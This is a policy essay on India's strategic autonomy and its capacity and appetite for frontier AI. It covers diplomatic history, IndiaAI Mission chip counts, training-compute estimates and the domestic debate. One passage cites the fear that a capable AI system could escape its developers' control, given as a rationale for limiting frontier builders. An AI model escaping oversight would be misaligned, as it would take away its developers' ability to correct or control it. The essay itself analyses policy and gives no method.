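# India's strategic autonomy between American and Chinese AI offers

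## What is strategic autonomy, and what would forgoing frontier AI ask of India?

India is the world's most populous country and, as of 2025, its fifth-largest economy. It has nuclear weapons, an unsettled border with China, a growing defence and technology relationship with the United States and a much older one with Russia. Under a policy Indian officials call strategic autonomy, India works with several powers but belongs to no military alliance, so that binding commitments don't limit its decisions. American and Chinese companies lead in artificial intelligence, and some writers on AI agreements would like other countries to promise not to train the most capable models, in exchange for something. Whether India would ever make such a promise depends on what strategic autonomy has meant in practice and on the exact terms.

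### From non-alignment to multi-alignment

Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, kept the country out of both Cold War blocs. He gave his reasons at the Bandung conference, a 1955 meeting of newly independent Asian and African states. In *Speech to Bandung Conference Political Committee, 1955*, Nehru (1955) said of the blocs, "I belong to neither and I propose to belong to neither". He argued that India would lose its identity if it joined one. He also thought that pacts made their members less safe by bringing atomic weapons nearer, and that a country that looked to great powers for sustenance was weak.

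This policy, later called non-alignment, never meant neutrality. *India's Foreign Policy Reconfiguration* (Cogo Morales, 2025) points out that India took positions on disputes that affected it, above all Kashmir and the Chinese border. Nehru had held down defence spending for years when China defeated India in a border war in 1962. His successors built up the armed forces and grew warier of Beijing.

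In August 1971, with Pakistan's eastern half (now Bangladesh) in revolt and Washington seeking better relations with China, India signed the twenty-year *Treaty of Peace, Friendship and Co-operation* with the Soviet Union (Ministry of External Affairs, 1971). Article IX committed the two countries to consult at once and take "appropriate effective measures" if either was attacked or threatened with attack. Each also promised to join no military alliance directed against the other and to take on no obligation incompatible with the treaty. Moscow declared its respect for non-alignment, and the Indian government told Parliament that the treaty strengthened that policy (Parliament of India, 1971). *India's Strategic Autonomy and the Politics of Distance from the West*, by the foreign-policy scholar C. Raja Mohan (2026), calls the treaty an alignment in substance. Mohan notes that India had condemned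 the Anglo-French attack on Suez in 1956 while equivocating over Hungary, and that it later declined to condemn the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Quibbles about the word "consult" aside, Raja Mohan has the stronger argument. India did give up some freedom in the 1971 treaty, namely the freedom to join the other side. But the treaty put no limit on what India could build, and India tested a nuclear device three years later.

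The phrase "strategic autonomy" came much later. Shyam Saran (2026), in *India's Strategic Autonomy*, dates it to his time as foreign secretary, the top post in India's diplomatic service. In July 2005 India and the United States announced plans to negotiate a civil nuclear trade agreement. Around the turn of that year Saran told visitors from an American think tank that the deal would leave India free to differ with Washington on other matters, such as Myanmar and Nepal. When they asked whether this was non-alignment again, he answered that strategic autonomy was India's lasting aim and that non-alignment had been the means of pursuing it in one period.

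He defines it as a state's capacity to take "relatively autonomous decisions" on matters of vital interest. He includes "relatively" deliberately, because a government that treated every interest as absolute would have no room for diplomacy. He uses the nuclear talks to show what a state can and cannot concede. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its weapons facilities and to put the civilian ones under international safeguards, but it would not accept any limit on the size or further development of its arsenal.

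Raja Mohan is more critical of the idea, arguing that Indians invoke it almost entirely against Washington. They rarely describe dependence on Russian weapons as a loss of autonomy, and they treat a far deeper dependence on Chinese components, drug ingredients and rare-earth magnets as an economic weakness. He says Saran introduced the term to calm domestic critics of the nuclear deal, though Saran's own account, in which Americans heard it first, fits a message to Washington at least as well. Raja Mohan grants that the policy is partly real insurance. In August 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on Indian goods to 50 per cent, in part to punish India for buying Russian oil. If he is right that Indians apply the idea so unevenly, they would resist an American request for a formal promise more than an equally confining dependence that developed through trade.

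Under Narendra Modi, prime minister since 2014, the favoured term has been multi-alignment. Marie Izuyama, in *India's Multi-Alignment*, a study from Japan's defence research institute, notes that the foreign ministry's official documents avoid the term, while the minister, S. Jaishankar, uses it often. Cogo Morales describes strategic autonomy as the room to decide, and multi-alignment, a wide network of partnerships, as the means of enlarging it. So India belongs to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia, and also to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation with Russia and China. Izuyama finds that Indian diplomats call for a "multipolar world" in BRICS but drop the phrase when dealing with Indo-Pacific maritime security, where they act as a like-minded partner of the Americans and their allies.

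Jaishankar gave the best-known recent statement of the policy at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2026, when asked whether a new trade agreement with the United States would compel India to buy less Russian oil. "We are very much wedded to strategic autonomy," he replied, according to the Free Press Journal's *'We Are Very Much Wedded To Strategic Autonomy'* (2026). He said the commitment ran through India's history and across its political parties, and that he might well make choices others disliked. He also said that oil companies chose what to buy based on availability, cost and risk.

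The oil figures complicate this. S&P Global's *India says it is diversifying oil sources to bolster energy security* (2026) reports that Russian exports to India had already fallen to 436,000 barrels a day in January 2026, from 1.5 million a year earlier. A New York Times article that month, reprinted as the Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026), said American demands over Russian oil had backed India into a corner. The figures alone are not enough to tell how much of the fall was due to pressure and how much to price. Still, the episode suggests that an Indian government may change what it does while refusing to call the change a concession. A request to forgo frontier AI would be different, because its purpose would be to get India to make the concession openly.

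### Partners and allies

In July 2020, while Indian and Chinese troops were in a standoff in the Himalayan region of Ladakh, Jaishankar said that India had never been part of an alliance system and never would be, according to StratNews Global's *India Won't Be Part Of Any Alliance*. That summer was a likely time for India to join an alliance if fear of China were enough to push it into one.

An alliance, in the sense he was rejecting, commits its members to respond when one of them is attacked, though often more loosely than people suppose. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the American military academy at West Point, examined five defence arrangements in the Indo-Pacific, including the American treaties with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines. None obliges a partner to come to another's military defence. The parties undertake to "act", but the texts don't specify how; in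 the treaty with Australia and New Zealand, each party will act under its own constitutional processes. Governments then strengthen the promise by specifying what would trigger it. In the U.S. Department of War's *U.S.-Philippines Bilateral Defense Guidelines* (2023), for instance, the two countries reaffirmed that an armed attack on a coast guard vessel anywhere in the South China Sea would invoke their treaty.

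India has no such arrangement with anyone. Its main defence document with Washington is a ten-year framework signed on 31 October 2025. The official summary, the U.S. Department of War's *Framework for the U.S.-India Major Defense Partnership* (2025), lists joint exercises, shared logistics, secure communications, exchange of geospatial information, joint weapons production and collaboration on AI. It mentions deterring conflict but contains no commitment by either country to act if someone attacks the other, which makes it weaker on that point than India's 1971 treaty with the Soviet Union.

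Partnerships of this kind suit India because it can deepen one without dropping the rest. They also limit its exposure when a partner changes course. In June 2026, Jaishankar said that new American terms of engagement had in many ways not affected India directly because it was not in NATO, though he conceded that tariffs had hit everybody (The Morung Express, *Always be clear, we follow an India-first policy*, 2026). The drawback is that no outside power has promised to help if fighting with China resumes. This gap is serious because, as South Asian Voices (2025) argues, India's alignments have followed its need for a friendly veto on Kashmir at the UN Security Council and for a counterweight to Chinese power.

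### Frontier AI and the case for few builders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the capacity to train them. A general-purpose model can write software, analyse intelligence and plan an experiment, unlike a system that only reads X-rays. To train a frontier model, a developer runs many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to fit an enormous body of text and other data.

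The processing power that this takes, known as compute, offers a rough way to draw a line. Engineers count it in single arithmetical operations, or FLOP. For the standard kind of language model they estimate the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One with ten times the parameters, on the same data, takes 6 × 10²⁵. An agreement that set its limit at 10²⁵ would allow the first and forbid the second. (The figure is only an illustration.) Developers keep learning to get better models out of the same compute, so a fixed number would hold capability down for a while and then stop doing so. A government that signed up to a limit would probably have to expect later, tighter ones.

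Proponents of keeping most states below such a line fear that a sufficiently capable system could escape its developers' control or help somebody make a weapon, and that the harm would spread beyond the country that trained it. Each additional developer adds another chance of a disastrous mistake and another place from which a spy can steal a finished model. More developers also intensify the race, in which each skimps on safety for fear of falling behind. Inspectors can watch a few large data centres more easily than dozens spread over many countries.

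The obvious precedent is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and which India never signed. Modi compared AI to nuclear technology at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that both are immensely destructive but can be used for good, the Oman Observer reported. He used the comparison to argue for giving AI a direction and using it to help people, and India's message at the summit was about how to govern and use AI.

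There are two good objections to the case for limiting frontier AI to a few builders. The first is that the dangers it describes come first from whoever is in the lead, and a rule that left the leaders free would not slow them. The second is that a bargain in which today's leaders kept building and everyone else stopped would look to New Delhi very much like an attempt to lock in the leaders' rank. Constantino Xavier, in *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, describes a deep concern there that others are using new technologies to freeze the present order and deny rising powers room to grow.

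### Four things that "forgoing" can mean

India might lack the capacity to build frontier AI because it doesn't have the chips, money or researchers. This would still harm India. Vijay Kumar Saraswat, a member of the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, warns in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that when a state uses foreign algorithms for satellite-image analysis, border control and battlefield decisions, their owners gain leverage over it. But India would keep the right to try again once it had the means.

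A government might also decide that the money for frontier AI is better spent elsewhere. Saraswat himself recommends "selective autonomy", by which he means concentrating on high-impact fields instead of attempting technological dominance. A later cabinet could reverse such a decision without anyone's permission, so India would keep its formal autonomy, but it would lose time. By Saraswat's account, early advantages in data, chips and talent reinforce themselves, so a country that changed its mind after five years would have more catching up to do.

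Forgoing frontier AI in the strict sense would mean promising a patron, most plausibly the United States, not to train models above an agreed level, in return for protection or access. India could not then change its mind without breaking its word. It would also lose some bargaining power with other suppliers, who would know that it could not build its own models. The patron could withdraw access to a model in a day, but India could not quickly make up for years of missed experience, and the patron would have kept building in the meantime. Nothing in the 1971 Indo-Soviet treaty resembles such a promise, which comes close to the cap on India's nuclear arsenal that Saran's negotiators refused.

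A verified limit under a treaty would bind many states at once. Inspectors might count chips, visit data centres and check the records of large training runs. India would give up the option to build frontier AI and a good deal of secrecy, perhaps including secrecy about military computing. In return, China might be held to the same limit, which India could not secure through a promise to Washington. Much would depend on whether the limit applied equally or let the leading countries stay above it, as the NPT did for the nuclear powers. Xavier sees no realistic prospect of binding treaties on AI, and thinks New Delhi most fears a grand bargain between the United States and China made without India.

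Commentators discuss both kinds of promise, but as of December 2026 no government has publicly asked India for either, and no private request has come to light. The documents India has signed with Washington point towards more joint work on AI. The defence framework provides for it, and Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group that India joined in February 2026, exists partly to secure chips for AI.

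### What another government could offer

An inducement is a benefit offered in exchange for such a promise. Five kinds come up:

- Protection would be a commitment by a stronger power to help India if another state attacked or threatened it.
- Assured access would be a commitment that a foreign supplier or government will keep models or chips available to India, including in a crisis.
- Compute would mean chips, or guaranteed time on someone else's, for Indian companies, universities and public services to use below the agreed level.
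- Shared benefits would give India a portion of what frontier AI yields elsewhere, whether as money, medicines or scientific results.
- Status would be a recognised place among the powers that write the rules, for example a seat on the body that supervises the limit.

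## How close is India to building frontier AI?

The value of these offers to India depends partly on what it could build without them. In 2026 an Indian company released a mid-sized language model trained from scratch in India on government-subsidised chips. Nobody in India has trained a model near the frontier, and the gap is wide. By October 2026 officials were complaining that too few Indians wanted the available chips, although people usually blame the gap on a chip shortage.

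### The IndiaAI Mission and its chips

The main public effort is the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing, datasets, Indian models, training and start-ups. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, according to the OECD. (A crore is ten million and a lakh is a hundred thousand.) *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (Suri, 2025) puts that at about $1.3 billion over five years. As far as the public record shows, the cabinet had not approved a successor by early December 2026. That year it committed about twelve times the AI budget to the second phase of its chip-making programme, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026).

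The government doesn't own most of the mission's chips. Cloud companies, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, bid to supply graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, at a low hourly price. Start-ups, universities and public bodies then apply for time on them. A committee reviews the larger requests and can pay up to 40 per cent of the cost. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science estimates that this lowers the price of the cheaper chips to about ₹70 an hour.

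The IndiaAI Mission first aimed for 10,000 GPUs. In March 2026 Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, told Parliament that it had 38,231 (Lokmat Times, *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved*, 2026). American firms supplied all of them, according to *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026). The total includes 1,050 of Google's AI processors, which aren't strictly GPUs (ICAI, *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*).

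Later totals differ. *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation* gives 62,000, with an eventual goal of 200,000, while the headline of Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026) gives 45,000. Some of the confusion probably comes from mixing up chips the government has approved with chips that are running. In June 2025, the government had approved 34,333, but suppliers had installed only about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. The March 2026 figure is the last exact official one, and the safest to use.

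Low demand is a separate problem. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government is therefore likely to encourage suppliers to sell GPU time to customers worldwide. It also plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winners of the latest bidding round, which is for 10,000 more chips, and give it out as applicants come forward.

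The official figures are consistent with that complaint. By July 2026 the mission had sanctioned 9.318 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Spread over 38,231 chips, that is about ten days' use of each chip. The true total may be higher. The start-up Sarvam AI had a cluster of 4,096 Nvidia H100s for its models, and running a cluster that size day and night would use up 9.318 million GPU-hours in 95 days. Either Sarvam had the cluster for a fairly short time or the total leaves out some of the grants to model developers.

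### What Indian developers have trained

The mission has picked 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 large and eight small. Sarvam's models are the most advanced so far. At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Sarvam announced two open-weight models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B. Both use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The larger one has 106 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion for each token, so it takes much less computing power to train and run than its size suggests. Sarvam says it trained the 105B on 12 trillion tokens and the 30B on 16 trillion, and that it developed every stage of the training in-house.

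The best independent evidence is *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that combines several tests into one index. The 105B scored 18 and the 30B scored 12, up from 8 for Sarvam's previous model, which it had adapted from one by the French company Mistral. This is real progress, but the best American models and the best Chinese open-weight models that spring scored more than twice as high as the 105B.

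Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B (Flagship Chat LLM)* gives a more flattering account, saying that the model matches or beats most frontier models "of its class" and scores 88.3 per cent on the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school pupils. Both this account and the broader index can be right, since "its class" leaves out the largest models and developers can train a fairly small model to be very good at contest mathematics. The index is the better guide to distance from the frontier, but it probably understates Sarvam's performance in Indian languages, which a general index barely tests and in which the company also claims the best results.

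Other teams have released smaller or more specialised models. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has launched multilingual models and plans a range from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. In November 2026 the IndiaAI Mission released EKA-1, by Soket, and Dhīr, by ZenteiQ. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) describes EKA-1 as a model for reasoning, coding and agents that covers English and all 22 of India's scheduled languages and is tailored to banking and cybersecurity. Soket had planned a model with 120 billion parameters, but the announcement doesn't give EKA-1's size. Dhīr comes in versions of 2 and 5 billion parameters, though ZenteiQ originally planned models of up to 80 billion. Both versions are small enough to run on a phone and are intended for defence and government users who need to work offline.

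Later that month, the government launched Chariot-1, a language model and a speech generator that were pre-trained from scratch in India. Most models split Indian scripts into many more tokens than English, so the same sentence takes more compute to process in Hindi or Tamil. To reduce the number of tokens, Chariot's developers mapped 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 shared letters. According to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), this method needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than OpenAI's, and improves performance on Indian languages by 5 to 8 per cent for the same compute. If these figures, which come from the developers, are accurate, Indian teams can do more with the chips they have, at least for work in Indian languages.

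### What the chips could train

The rule of thumb for training compute, C ≈ 6 × N × D, shows how far these models are from the frontier. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters in use, so for Sarvam 105B

C ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰ × (1.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

Sarvam AI's 30B model has 2.4 billion active parameters, excluding those that encode its vocabulary, according to the company's *Sarvam-30B*. Its training compute comes to about 2 × 10²³ floating-point operations.

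The mission has handed out far more compute than that. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used for training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40 per cent of it, or 4 × 10¹⁴. If every sanctioned hour were on such a chip, the total would be

9.318 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That would cover the main training run of Sarvam 105B about eighteen times, or somewhat fewer in practice, because mixture-of-experts models tend to use chips less efficiently. It is also more than three times the 2.8 million GPU-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for the final training run of its V3 model in late 2024. V3 was the basis for R1, which Suri says caused panic in the American AI sector in January 2025. DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments, which may have taken a good deal more. Still, India had by then committed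 enough GPU-hours for a run of that size, but had spread them over 237 projects.

If all 38,000 chips were H100s, running them together for 100 days would deliver about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but many are not. Business Standard reports that 14,376 of the 18,693 chips in the first bidding round were H100s or the closely related H200s, and ICAI's list for the third round adds about 3,150 processors of similar power, bringing the total to about 17,500. The speed of the rest is harder to estimate because the second round's price list, in the Press Information Bureau's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), ranges from Nvidia's B200, roughly twice as fast as an H100, to its L4, roughly an eighth as fast. If the rest averaged a third of an H100's speed, the whole pool would equal about 24,400 H100s and deliver about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

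The chips are spread across many data centres belonging to some fifteen companies, which is a more serious difficulty. During a large training run, chips constantly exchange results over very fast connections, so chips in separate cities can't easily replace one big cluster. The Centre for Society and Policy calls India's capacity fragmented for this reason. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s, the largest cluster that the mission has publicly tied to one developer, would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

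| Training run or pool of chips | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B, main training run | 7 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek V3, main training run | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| All GPU-hours sanctioned by July 2026, as H100s | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Sarvam's 4,096 H100s for 100 days | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 (2023), outside estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| The mission's 38,000 chips for 100 days | 0.8–1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Largest models of 2025, outside estimates | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

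Outside estimates of training compute are rough because leading developers rarely publish their figures, and their 2026 models presumably used more than their 2025 ones. The Centre for Society and Policy says a frontier run can need 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs. That now looks like a minimum, because 20,000 H100s would provide only about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. So even if the mission's entire pool could be linked together and cleared of other users, it would provide only a sixth to a quarter of the compute used to train the largest models of 2025. Sarvam 105B used about one seven-hundredth as much as those models.

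### Data centres and their owners

Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the supply of AI chips for rent in India. The Centre for Society and Policy warns that export controls or a political dispute could cut off access to the best of them. (Amazon's cloud business helped fund the centre's research, so the warning is hardly self-serving.)

The Indian company Yotta, owned by the Hiranandani property group, also plans to install 95,000 Nvidia GPUs in Delhi for $7.5 billion, according to Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race*. That would be two and a half times the mission's pool. If Yotta put most of the GPUs in one well-connected cluster, India would have a site that could train models close to the largest of 2025, though it would still depend on Nvidia for the chips.

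The state's own machines are much smaller. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government has ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) for a public data centre in Delhi. Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026) reports that the government's scientific programme, the National Supercomputing Mission, has 40 machines with a combined 68 petaflops, or 0.068 exaflops, as of September 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because scientific work needs more precise arithmetic than AI does. The AIRAWAT system, for instance, reaches about 410 petaflops at AI precision when joined to a sister machine, but only 8.5 in sustained scientific use.

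The most unusual project is an 8-exaflop supercomputer that G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, agreed in February 2026 to set up in India with the American chip company Cerebras and an Emirati university. If the 8 exaflops are at AI precision, the machine would roughly match 8,000 H100s and could deliver nearly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about twice what Sarvam's cluster could. According to Joshi, the funding is Emirati, the chips are American, the expertise comes from both countries, and the machine will operate in India under Indian rules, which require the data to stay there. India and the UAE formalised the deal when Modi visited Abu Dhabi in May.

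Joshi sees this as a good model of "managed interdependence", in which a country accepts some foreign parts but sets the rules for using them. A foreign-funded machine on Indian soil costs India little and keeps sensitive data at home, but it would not be sovereign AI in the strict sense. Joshi cites reports that G42 is creating a network of facilities that it builds, owns and operates for governments, and that India was the first to sign up. An Indian court could stop G42 from exporting Indian data, but could not make Cerebras supply spare parts or software updates. G42 is also exposed to American pressure. In 2023 the Biden administration restricted chip exports to the Emirates over their ties to Chinese technology firms, and the Emirates then cut back on Chinese technology and moved closer to American suppliers.

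### Researchers and data

India trains many engineers but loses most of its best AI researchers. According to Suri, they usually take an undergraduate degree in India, often at one of the Indian Institutes of Technology, then go to the United States or Europe for graduate study and a career. In 2019 nearly all of India's leading AI researchers went abroad, but by 2022 almost 20 per cent had stayed, according to a tracker by the think tank MacroPolo cited by Suri. The increase is encouraging, but the data predate both the IndiaAI Mission and the steep rise in pay at American laboratories.

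The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has said that the mission is also encouraging a "reverse brain drain", but the government's announcement doesn't include a count of people who have returned. By July 2026 the government had awarded 686 fellowships, from undergraduate to doctoral level, at 178 institutions, and more than 2.65 million people had completed an introductory AI course. The course may help Indians use AI at work, but a few dozen people who have already run very large training jobs would matter more for building frontier models. Suri recommends four to six well-funded research centres with globally competitive salaries to attract them.

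Company figures show the same imbalance. The Centre for Society and Policy found about 276 Indian firms working on AI models and the software around them. Around 240 of these make developer tools, and few train their own large models. Officials often cite a Stanford ranking from November 2025 that puts India third globally for AI "vibrancy", and India is the second-largest contributor to AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Both reflect how many Indians build with AI, which takes different skills from training the largest models.

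Data is a smaller obstacle, but still a problem for models meant to excel in Indian languages. American platforms hold much of what Indians write and record online. Suri notes that Sarvam had to rely partly on synthetic data, which is text generated by another model. A public campaign to collect volunteers' voice recordings in Indian languages had gathered fewer than 80,000 usable samples by late 2025.

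### What money can close

At the mission's price of about ₹140 an hour for an H100, running 38,000 chips for 100 days would cost roughly ₹1,280 crore, an eighth of the mission's budget. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 350 million H100-hours and cost about ₹4,900 crore, nearly half the budget. Commercial rates would be perhaps two or three times higher, and experiments, failed runs and salaries would add a great deal. Even so, the government could afford this if it chose to, since it has found ₹1.27 lakh crore for semiconductors.

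India may be about to buy that many GPU-hours anyway. Running 10,000 new chips for five years would provide 438 million, 47 times what the mission had sanctioned by July 2026. The plan is to divide this capacity among start-ups, researchers and universities, which is a reasonable way to spread AI through the economy but poorly suited to training one very large model. Putting the chips in a single cluster would take a political decision more than extra money. Higher salaries could bring some researchers back to India, and paying people to record speech could fill many of the gaps in language data.

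Even with new funding for chipmaking, India will probably import its AI processors well into the 2030s. Of the 12 chip projects it had approved by mid-2026, nine are packaging plants, which assemble and test chips, and two will make compound semiconductors, a specialised kind. Only one is a conventional silicon factory, according to The Pioneer's *Finance Ministry panel clears Rs 1.25 lakh cr outlay for ISM 2.0* (2026), and it will make older kinds of chip than those in AI data centres. Indian engineers design advanced chips, but foreign factories would have to make them. Every plan for a larger cluster therefore depends on American companies being willing to sell processors and the US government letting them.

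India also cannot buy the experience that leading laboratories have gained from years of large training runs, except by hiring the people who have it. Sarvam's engineers have learned to run about 4,000 chips together. A cluster ten times larger breaks down more often and has faults that never appear at the smaller scale, and a team learns to handle these problems mostly by running a cluster of that size. The frontier will keep advancing while they learn. The last of the computing hours that the government now plans to buy would come in the early 2030s, on chips that would by then be several generations old.

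## Does India want a frontier model of its own?

The Indian government wants Indian models and is paying for 20 of them. It has been much less clear about whether it wants one that competes with the best American and Chinese systems. If it doesn't, it would give up little by promising to forgo frontier AI, and another government might not have to offer much in return for that promise.

### What the government says

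The fullest official answer comes from *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the finance ministry's Economic Survey 2025-26, issued in January 2026. The ministry's economists advise against pursuing frontier models. Catching up, they write, would bring "prohibitive fiscal costs" for an approach to AI that they consider increasingly unsustainable. Large data centres would also compete with homes and factories for electricity and water. The economists prefer many small models, each made for a particular job and able to run on a phone or an ordinary computer.

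To see what would hold back more computing capacity, the economists simulated Indian data-centre operators over 40 quarters. Operators first struggled to get finance, but after that most of the waiting was for GPUs. When the simulation made borrowing easy and raised India's share of world GPU demand from 4 to 6 per cent, operators got their loans sooner and then queued for chips. This was a stress test, not a forecast, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that chips arrive late and unpredictably. It also assumes strong demand, which looks doubtful for the government's own subsidised chips.

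The same chapter also gives reasons for India to pursue a frontier model. Its economists warn that relying on foreign companies for AI could limit India's diplomatic choices, and they concede in a footnote that the frontier work already under way will yield know-how that helps smaller models too. They doubt that India should pay for frontier development now, but they don't say it should never build a frontier model.

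Budget speeches are vaguer. In February 2025 the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, allotted ₹20,000 crore to a research scheme led by the private sector and promised to explore a fund for "deep tech" start-ups, according to Hindustan Times' *In AI stimulus, India allots 500 crore for centre of excellence*. The scheme offers cheap long-term loans for technologies past the earliest stages of research, and training a frontier model is not its stated purpose. *India AI Mission* (2026), a budget analysis by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, puts the scheme's total at ₹1 lakh crore over six years, but shows that the government cut its estimate of first-year spending from ₹20,000 crore to ₹3,000 crore.

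Ministers mostly talk about using AI. *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), recounts how the Indian hosts of the February 2026 AI Impact Summit turned the discussion from building frontier models to using AI in farming, health and schools. The hosts also set a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of the year. In November the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the government was "very focused on making India the application capital of the world" and was finalising a plan for an Indian-designed GPU (Open Magazine, *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*). The IndiaAI Mission's slogan, which PIB, the government's press office, gives as "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India", is broad enough to fit almost any level of ambition.

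Some officials sound bolder. In June S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said that India "won't be second to anybody in an effort of this nature", according to The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026). He was referring to Varya, a video model with 14 billion parameters whose main selling point is its low running cost. Krishnan was answering people who say that Indians can't make models at all, so his remark is weak evidence that India plans to overtake anyone.

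In November an official claimed that some Indian models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of the leading frontier ones, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). The basis for this figure is unclear. On Artificial Analysis's general index that spring, Sarvam 105B scored less than half as much as the best American models. Officials may nonetheless tell critical government departments, in Delhi and in the states, to avoid foreign frontier models completely, and they have asked the defence sector to review how it could use models from the IndiaAI Mission. If the government did this, it would be accepting weaker models in return for control.

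In September K. B. S. Sidhu, a former civil servant from Punjab, asked for the state's share of a ₹20,000 crore "National Frontier AI and Compute Fund", which the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) describes as the central government's. A fund with that name and size would be the clearest official sign yet of interest in a frontier model. But Sidhu wanted the money for farming, water management and Punjabi-language models, and if other states made similar claims, there might not be much left for one very large model.

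### The case for a national effort

Bigger proposals came in June 2026, after Washington ordered the suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes one for a fund of ₹500 billion (₹50,000 crore, or about $5 billion) a year. Each year's money would be nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's whole five-year budget. It would pay for about ten training runs on the scale of the largest models of 2025 at the mission's subsidised chip prices, or three to five at commercial prices.

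In his column *The Anthropic Suspension* (2026), the Indian major general Dilawar Singh calls for heavy investment in domestic AI for the sake of strategic autonomy. Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan had already warned of "technological colonisation", a phrase that Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) repeated after the American order. Raghavan sells Indian models, but the worry is reasonable. If AI ends up in power grids, weapons and government offices, a country that can only buy it has to accept the terms set by the sellers and their governments. And if India waits until it urgently needs a large model, it won't have people who know how to train one.

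The objections concern the Indian state as much as the cost. Business Today's *'Blaming Infosys, Murthy, Nandan is misplaced'* (2026) reports that Chinmay Singh, a start-up founder, said he would refuse a government offer of $10 billion to build an AI laboratory in India. He blames the bureaucracy. In *Sovereign AI*, a Hindi newspaper column, Rishabh Raj (2026) argues that the government should leave models to private companies and work on skills, financial reform and cooperation with other countries.

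The budget figures give these sceptics some support. The government cut its first-year estimate for a research scheme from ₹20,000 crore to ₹3,000 crore, so it would probably struggle to spend ₹50,000 crore a year well. It also could not count on private investors to choose what to fund. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) puts Indian investment in AI at about a fiftieth of the American figure. Sarvam raised $300 million in June in a round led by the software company HCLTech, according to Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026). That is a lot for an Indian start-up, but it would be a small part of the proposed fund.

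### Applications first, on borrowed models

The best-known opponent of an Indian frontier effort is Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the software company Infosys and led the creation of India's digital identity system. In 2024 he said that India should not build "one more LLM" (large language model) and should become the "use-case capital of the world". After the American order, critics found the remark and attacked him for it online, as Business Today's *Why Nandan Nilekani is facing social media heat after US Anthropic curbs* (2026) describes. Five months later Vaishnaw used nearly the same phrase. The suspension seems to have changed the public argument on this point more than it changed the minister's.

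Nilekani's side can point to how much Indians already use AI. Yadav (2026), in *The fable lesson*, cites a survey in which 41 per cent of Indian workers used AI almost every day, against 26 per cent in China and 19 per cent in the United States. Yadav thinks that trying to match the frontier without a domestic chip industry would take money and attention away from this strength.

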